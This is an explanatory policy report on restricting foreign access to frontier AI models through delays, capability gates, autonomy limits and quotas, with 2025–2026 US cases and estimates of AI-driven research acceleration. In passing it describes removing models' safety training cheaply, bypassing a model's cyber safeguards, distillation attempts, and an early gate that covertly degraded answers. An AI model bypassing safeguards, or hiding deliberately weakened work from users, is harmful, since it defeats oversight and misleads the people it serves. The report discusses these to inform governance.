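# Delayed and restricted access to frontier AI models for foreign recipients

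## What are delayed and capability-gated access tiers?

Delayed and capability-gated access tiers are terms of service that give foreign users a weaker form of an advanced AI model than the model's owner uses itself or sells at home. Suppose a government wants AI for its hospitals, tax office and exporters, and a foreign company owns the best model. The company could offer last year's model (delayed access) or this year's model without the ability to help train AI systems (capability-gated access). Either offer would give the hospitals a capable assistant while giving the country's own AI laboratories less help in catching up, which is the purpose of the restriction.

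In this report, the provider is the company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time), together with the government that can restrict its sale. The recipient is the foreign state, firm or laboratory that gets access. An access tier is a level of service available to one class of recipients but not another. Tiers can also favour foreign recipients. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, urges governments to have AI companies build schemes that preserve access for cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states even when general access stops.

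### Why the model has to stay with the provider

An AI model consists of weights, a very large set of learned numbers. A provider can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model (an open-weight model), or keep them on its own computers and answer requests over the internet (hosted access). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes more levels of access. People could use the image generator Midjourney only through its own interface. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also available to other companies' software through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, or train it a little further for their own needs. All three are hosted access in the broad sense, because the weights never leave the provider. Meta's Llama 3 is an open-weight model, because users could download it.

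*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls a host keeps after release: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, cutting off customers and withdrawing the model. None of these controls apply to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safeguards, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, and the developer may never know. The paper cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

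Hosting a model does not guarantee that its protections will hold either. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning service. But a host can notice such an attack and stop it, and can cut off access quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company moved to disable two models for every customer on the same day that a US order barred foreign nationals from using them.

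So a delay is the only restriction described below that a developer can reliably apply to an open-weight release, and it ends permanently on the day of publication. A partial exception is filtering the training data so that the model never learns some dangerous subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as useful for open-weight models, but notes that the filtering makes errors and is difficult to do at scale. Filtering out the knowledge needed to train neural networks, while keeping the model good at programming, would be much harder than filtering out virology.

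### Four ways to weaken a service

A delay is the time between a model's first use, by the provider or in the provider's home country, and its release to the recipient. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might trade abroad, Michel Justen (2024) suggests offering models one to three generations behind the leading ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had something like a two-month delay in 2026, based on profession rather than nationality. It gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies the first of its "Mythos-class" models in April and released a model of that class to the general public in June. With delays like these, the recipient gets each improvement a fixed number of months after the provider does. An offer of one old model with no upgrades is much harsher, because the gap widens with every release.

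Refusal of AI-development tasks is a capability gate because it restricts what a model will do, regardless of the model's age. Anthropic's June 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, has such a gate, described in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen traffic for attempts to accelerate frontier AI development, such as work on pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), on the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, or on the design of AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason attached, unless they have opted in to this switch to an older model, called fallback.

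In the gate's first version, Fable 5 answered flagged requests itself, but hidden interventions made the answers less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company decided to make the restriction visible after criticism. A covert gate is harder to probe and evade, but it gives every customer some reason to suspect that a poor answer was deliberately degraded.

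An autonomy limit caps how long a model may work without a person's approval, with which tools, or in how many copies. Toh and Jain offer a scale that would do for writing one, though they devised it to sort AI systems into tiers:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answer direct prompts only |
| 1 | Use tools within a single turn, with human confirmation |
| 2 | Carry out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
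| 3 | Work for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions |
| 4 | Acquire resources, launch further agents or modify its own deployment |

A provider might limit a recipient to level 2 while its own staff use the same model at level 4. The level limits what the model is permitted to do and is separate from its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of a full working day is still a level 2 system if somebody must approve each step.

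Usage quotas cap how much output a user, firm or country may consume in a given period. In January 2025, Google let developers use Gemini 1.5 Pro for free up to a limit of 50 requests a day and 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. Paying customers could get more. A quota meant to slow a recipient's AI research would need a limit that the recipient could not pay to raise. It would also have to apply to all the recipient's accounts combined, or the recipient could get around it by opening more accounts.

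### What a restriction is for

Research uplift is the factor by which access to a model speeds up the recipient's own AI research. Providers also restrict models for other reasons, often using the same mechanisms. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and AI development, each for a different reason. Anthropic explained in its launch post that models of this class can find and exploit software flaws and carry out other parts of a cyberattack. In biology, it feared that well-resourced attackers might get help with dangerous research, so it sent most requests on the subject to the older model. Distillation means training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities, and Anthropic said it had already caught large-scale attempts. On AI development, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was concerned about speeding up other developers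 who may lack comparable safeguards, but was uncertain how severe that risk is.

Other companies draw a similar line. In the 2026 Safety Report's table of a dozen developers' safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft all list some form of automated AI research alongside weapons and cyberattacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how states could check an agreement to limit AI research, also treats the spread of AI able to automate that research as a separate danger. Under most plausible agreements, according to the paper, a party that wanted to automate forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. Hosted access provides neither, although a host that ignores how its model is used can still help with the research.

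The purposes differ most clearly in how much it matters who is asking. Help with a biological weapon is dangerous whoever receives it, so a rule against it applies to domestic and foreign users alike. The provider's own researchers want the model's help with training runs every day, and the provider sees that help as a problem only when a competitor gets it. Anthropic's gate on AI development applied to its general customers everywhere, whereas a tier for foreign recipients would use the same tool more selectively. A provider can also lift each gate separately. For example, Anthropic planned to give some vetted biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place.

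One restriction may serve several purposes. A delay that holds back foreign AI research also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the model. Limits on autonomy would hamper a long hacking campaign as well as a long series of machine-learning experiments. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), an early case for keeping models in the cloud, proposed query quotas to limit copying rather than to slow research in general. Copying matters to all the other designs because a recipient that distils a good enough substitute can run it without any gate, cap or quota.

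### Why share at all

The most obvious reason to offer a model abroad is that foreigners pay for it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), catalogues reasons beyond ordinary trade. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and identifies three ways to do it. A provider can share the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the proceeds, such as part of a company's profits or a government's tax revenue.

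These routes look very different to a provider worried about research uplift. Development resources directly support AI research, while recipients can spend proceeds on chips. Only access through a hosted service lets the provider keep some control after delivery, and all the tiers described above use this route.

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI, and these can conflict. One is growth in poorer countries, where price alone can shut people out. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. Another is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The third is geopolitical, since sharing can win partners and markets, reward states that adopt safety standards, and make losing an AI race look less disastrous, so that fewer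 states feel driven to run one. A tier that withholds help with AI development might do a lot for growth, but it works against self-determination, which includes the capacity to develop technology.

The geopolitical motive makes access a bargaining tool. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would offer its members safe AI technology in return for joining a governance regime, such as one with stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The paper also notes that if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and easy to spread, it is hard to share their benefits without also spreading their dangers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difficulty in its concept of benefit-sharing by making the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one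 of the pillars, alongside redistribution and technology transfer.

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can raise risks because it lets more people misuse the technology and because having more developers near the frontier puts more pressure on each to skip safety tests and release early. They allow that the harm could outweigh the benefits. They also cite models of competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which shared technology narrows the gap between a leading state and a lagging one, giving the lagging state a reason to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. These risks are an argument for capability gates. However, Dennis and colleagues write that sharing access without the capabilities most relevant to national security might be possible but would be hard to do, and that the remaining benefits could be limited.

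Justen's essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which passes on gains from AI without much altering the balance of power between provider and recipient, from power-sharing, which does alter it. Power-sharing includes handing over a frontier model's weights, granting a veto over how the provider deploys its systems, or allowing unmonitored use of its best models. Monitored access to frontier models counts as benefit-sharing, and Justen suggests that the United States could give allies such access to unreleased models in exchange for domestic measures against the spread of weaponised AI. Justen calls the boundary fuzzy, since even money starts to look like power when the sums are large and cannot be taken back. Research uplift blurs it further, because monitoring alone does not stop a hosted model from helping the recipient build a rival. If it helps enough, the provider has shared power unintentionally.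 A restricted tier is an attempt to keep access from becoming power-sharing.

### The skills in common

The trouble is that the skills that make a model worth buying are largely the same skills used to build AI. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 leads with software engineering. In it, the payments company Stripe reported that the model took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. AI laboratories could use the same skill on their own large code bases. The post also describes a week of largely autonomous genomics research by Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model with some safeguards lifted. During that research, it designed and trained its own machine-learning model, which is AI development of a sort.

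Evaluating any restriction therefore requires measuring both the slowdown gained (how much later the recipient reaches a given level of AI than it would with full access) and the value kept (the share of full access's economic benefit that the tier still delivers). Both depend on which uses the provider restricts, and ordinary businesses already do work close to the restricted uses. Ready (2026), who develops a small travel app, objected to Anthropic's gate in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. For the app, Ready had trained a custom system to rank search results and was fine-tuning CLIP, an image-and-text model that had been frontier research five years before. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrowly targeted at frontier work and should not affect the vast majority of AI development. If so, Ready would probably be unaffected, but a foreign laboratory could also keep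 using the model for the everyday programming, debugging and data handling that AI research requires.

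## Which tiers have governments and AI companies proposed or imposed?

Providers have restricted frontier AI several times since the start of 2025, mostly for fear of hacking and only rarely to hold back foreign AI research. The four main cases are all American:

| Restriction | Who lacked access | To what | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Adversaries entirely; most other countries above a cap | Advanced chips, and the weights of the largest closed models | Never enforced | Weapons, cyberattacks, military use, surveillance |
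| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Everyone outside about 50 organisations | Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a version with more safeguards went on sale | Cyberattacks |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | All foreign nationals, and in practice every customer | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Unpublished; according to Anthropic, a way around the cyber safeguards |
| Vetted preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Everyone outside about 20 companies | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | 13 days | Security testing, with cyberattacks a main worry |

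### Chips and weights, country by country

The Biden administration tried to sort all countries into three tiers with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the tiers. Eighteen allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access to American AI chips. Adversaries such as China stayed cut off. All other countries, including India and many NATO members, could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that after reaching an agreement with Washington.

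A company in the middle group could apply for a separate, much higher allowance if it accepted security requirements and gave assurances that it would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any single middle-group country.

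The rule also covered models. The law firm Perkins Coie writes in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any other country if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No model had reached that threshold at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise automatically as they improved, since restricting a closed model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model.

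*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, cites government experts' concerns that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist in mass surveillance. The document also describes large expected benefits for health care, education and food supply when trustworthy users run the models in secure conditions. The Carnegie commentary describes a broader aim of keeping physical control over the development and deployment of the most capable systems with the United States and its closest allies. This is the closest the US government has come to a tier meant to slow foreign AI development.

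But the rule limited chips and weights, not the use of a hosted model. An Indian bank or AI laboratory could have kept using the newest American model over the internet, though the laboratory would have had fewer chips for experiments than its American rivals.

The rule was modelled on an earlier deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for chip sales to several countries in the Middle East, and G42 wanted Nvidia's chips. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and the United States granted the licences. So a foreign company has accepted quite intrusive conditions in exchange for AI technology, but those conditions concerned its ties to China, and nobody asked G42 to limit its own AI work.

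Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the new administration dropped it two days before that deadline. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security criticized the rule for burdening American companies and harming relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The Bureau promised a replacement and told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime.

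In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had never formally rescinded the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule was therefore still legally in effect at that time, and exporters had to weigh the risk of later penalties for breaking it, even though nobody was enforcing it. The caps never constrained anyone, so there is no experience from which to judge how much they would have slowed a middle-group country.

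### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave cyber defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from the public because it feared how hackers would use it. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase among the partners. By the end of the month about 50 organisations had access, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

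The programme included some international partners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also evaluated Mythos Preview. It called the model a "step up" from earlier ones and thought more models with such abilities would probably follow. Most Americans and most foreigners had no access to the model.

Anthropic then proposed to add roughly 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing capacity was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

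Whoever was right about Anthropic's computers, the objection raises a reason for tiers unrelated to danger. A hosted model runs on a limited number of chips, and a government that relies on it may not want to wait behind other customers. Foreign recipients could have their access cut for that reason even if the US government trusted them completely. The dispute also shows that the government could try to set the size of a private company's access tier before it had a formal process for it.

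### The order of 12 June

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the order as creating a voluntary scheme under which developers would offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence for new models.

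On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received a US government export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive put nationals of allied and adversarial countries in the same tier.

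Anthropic also could not carry out the order as written. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available to everyone.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic says the government acted because researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic's account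 is correct, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them the ability that prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this finding, and the government has not published evidence of its own.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never against all foreigners at once. The article also notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The stated concern about hacking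 may be sincere, but it is hard to be sure it was the government's only concern.

Customers had to check for indirect use of the restricted models as well as control who logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, warned that sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents may send requests to a restricted model in the background. Some switch to the newest model automatically. An American company with a foreign contractor could therefore break the rule without anyone knowingly opening Fable 5, so it would have to trace every way that contractor's work might reach the model. A permanent tier based on nationality would require thousands of businesses to keep doing this indefinitely. A tier based on where the customer company is registered would be much easier to run, but also easier to get around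 through a subsidiary or reseller.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, while some American partners already had it. Service therefore differed by nationality, though this concerned a specialised model for a small group of users.

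The government attached conditions. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic wrote in a post that it would also give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff, and set aside computing power for their research.

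Foreigners regained access partly because Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. But the model became slightly less useful for everyone, because the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as the company admits.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved list

While the Anthropic models were still off the market, the White House's cyber security and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

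The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, which could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex. The public did not yet have access. OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes the companies as trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". That sounds milder than the memo reported by Quartz (2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve individual customers.

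The worry here was also cyber security. OpenAI judged that its strongest version, Sol, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out a complete attack. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The government still asked for limits on all three versions, including Luna, the fast and cheap one.

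OpenAI complied, but wrote in the same post that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department.

Accounts differ on whether the government had "approved" that release. A source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light. A White House official replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that no such permission existed or was needed, and that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now choosing which organisations would get early access to future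 models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

A preview like this delays access equally for foreign and American companies that are not on the list. The list becomes a tier against foreigners only if officials prefer American companies. With some 20 places to fill, American officials might well do so even without a written rule.

### Allies and the question of who tests first

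The June order treated all foreign countries alike, which allies had an immediate interest in changing. On 17 June, five days into the suspension, G7 leaders met AI executives, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in Evian, France. They discussed access for trusted partners, among other subjects. Such access would divide foreign recipients into at least two tiers, much as the Diffusion Rule had done for chips.

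American officials also asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute did, then reversed the request. The institute had evaluated Mythos Preview in April and had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Making safety testers wait, even briefly, means the provider may launch with fewer independent checks or launch later.

### The unpublished federal framework

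The executive order of 2 June gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

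It remained so in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, how soon British testers get access may again depend on Washington. Otherwise, foreign recipients could be no worse off under the framework than American ones.

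Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the June order was an implicit threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, but OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the quickest route to a wide release. The think tank, which is hostile to the administration, concedes that another government might legitimately have restricted Mythos. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A foreign buyer would also benefit from such a law, because it could at least read the grounds on which it might lose access.

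### Proposals for standing tiers

The episodes of 2026 were improvised, but Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that they will lead to something more permanent. By "export-grade intelligence" it means different hosted versions of the same American AI systems for different countries. It compares this to arms sales, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons and sold allies capable but more controlled alternatives. Unlike a fighter aircraft, which stays much the same after delivery, a hosted model can get worse overnight or disappear.

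The essay expects close allies such as Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom to bargain for better models, shorter delays and guarantees against sudden withdrawal. It urges Washington to agree an allied-access framework with them before the hierarchy hardens. The framework would have to answer three questions for each ally:

- What determines the level of capability it receives?
- Under what circumstances can the United States restrict that access?
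- What protects it from abrupt withdrawal?

It would also treat hosted access separately from transfers of model weights, and make clear when security concerns can alter an otherwise commercial release. In return, allies in the higher tiers would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on passing the technology on.

Part of the essay's reasoning concerns competition in AI development. It warns that a rival can absorb, copy or distil a frontier model sold everywhere, and it favours selling less advanced models widely, which spreads American standards and funds the next generation. But none of the commitments it asks of allies would limit their own AI research. The commitments would make it harder for American technology to leak through an ally to China, though the ally could still use the model to build a competitor. To prevent that too,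 a provider would have to add an access restriction or ask for a further promise, and the essay does not say what allies would want in return.

The Trump administration has also sought to export more American AI. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to sell allies and partners complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Sellers could impose a tier by choosing which model to include. But the chips matter more for research, because a buyer that controls them can train its own models on them, whatever the limits on the American model in the package.

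A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, is at the other end of the range. It would keep existing AI applications available while halting further advances. This resembles offering recipients one old model with no upgrades, except that the provider would have to stop as well. The gap between them would then stay the same, making a frozen tier much less insulting. However, existing models can already help with AI research, so the freeze would require controls on the research itself as well as access terms.

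### Cyber restrictions as evidence about AI research

Cyber security was the main justification for Glasswing, the June order and the GPT-5.6 preview. The Diffusion Rule had wider aims, but it never took effect in practice. Anthropic's own limit on Fable 5 was the only restriction in force that was aimed directly at AI development, and it was not specific to foreigners.

A provider can admit customers to a hosted model one at a time and reopen a suspended service in stages. But the systems Anthropic had in June 2026 could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality at short notice. Anthropic might have been able to keep its American customers connected if the order had given a few weeks' warning, or had named companies and countries instead of persons.

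These cases provide almost no evidence about whether tiers slow AI research. Even a foreign laboratory that stopped all work during the suspension would have lost only 18 days, and no laboratory had reason to stop, because Claude Opus 4.8 and competitors' models remained on sale. American customers also lost access to Fable 5, so its loss did not put foreign laboratories behind American ones. The interruption to AI research may have been greatest at Anthropic, because the directive covered its foreign employees.

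A restriction for cyber security can also end once defenders patch their software or the developer trains a better classifier. A tier meant to slow foreign AI research has no such end point, because the recipient can resume at full speed once it gets full access. The provider would have to keep the restriction for as long as it wanted the slowdown, perhaps for years. Throughout that time, customers would face the kind of disruption that lasted 18 days in June.

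## How much does frontier access speed up AI research, and how can a slowdown be measured?

The best public estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a single company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been a year or two earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping to build them. The estimate is uncertain, and a foreign laboratory with fewer chips would probably gain less. Restricting access to the best model removes only part of that gain, because the recipient will use the next best one it can get.

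### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Its team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews.

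The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of a benchmark index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR warned that Anthropic's fairly slow progress in earlier years may have made the later acceleration look larger, and that the models may have become better at the benchmarks than at less clearly defined work.

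METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, some staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

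Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it had taken out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. So Anthropic believes that competitors could speed up their research just by reading about how Anthropic does its own. Restricting access to a model does not prevent that kind of leak.

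Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of that acceleration below 50%, which would make the uplift less than about 1.5. Software progress depends on testing ideas, which takes computing power. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more chips to test them, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for research experiments. Separating the two contributions is partly an accounting choice for Anthropic, because AI made the extra chips worth buying, but it matters a good deal for a foreign laboratory that cannot buy them.

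A more basic objection is that AI assistance may not be the main cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's public index also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right about 2026 as well, a foreign laboratory could get much the same acceleration by learning the training method, whatever model its staff were allowed to use.

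Still, the estimates have been rising. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. By September one of its system cards gave a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure of 2 followed six weeks later. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that the company has passed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Any estimate of research uplift may therefore be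 out of date within months.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) analyzes what this increase implies for research, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the analysis.

Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. Kwa combines code and other work with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input always helps, but by less and less. Eight times the code then raises a researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. The laboratory also needs computing power, and here Kwa and Tadepalli both use a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

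research speed ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double the speed of research, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

The line count is the weakest part of this estimate, because AI may write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers' finished work was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Researchers also ask AI for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, and these are less useful than the code they used to write. Correcting for length alone, with a central guess of 1.83, lowers Kwa's estimated multiplier to about 2 for output per researcher and to between 1.4 and 1.5 for the speed of research. But the calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with reading,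 planning or writing, which is surely too pessimistic. Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents multiply output per researcher by 2.5 and the speed of research as a whole by about 1.7.

Kwa's and METR's figures for Anthropic both fall roughly between 1.4 and 1.8. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because Kwa's figures come from code output and METR's from benchmark scores.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

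Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance for chips, and access to the open web. Members of the teams behind the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

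The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics such as credentials and a bug in the agent software. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

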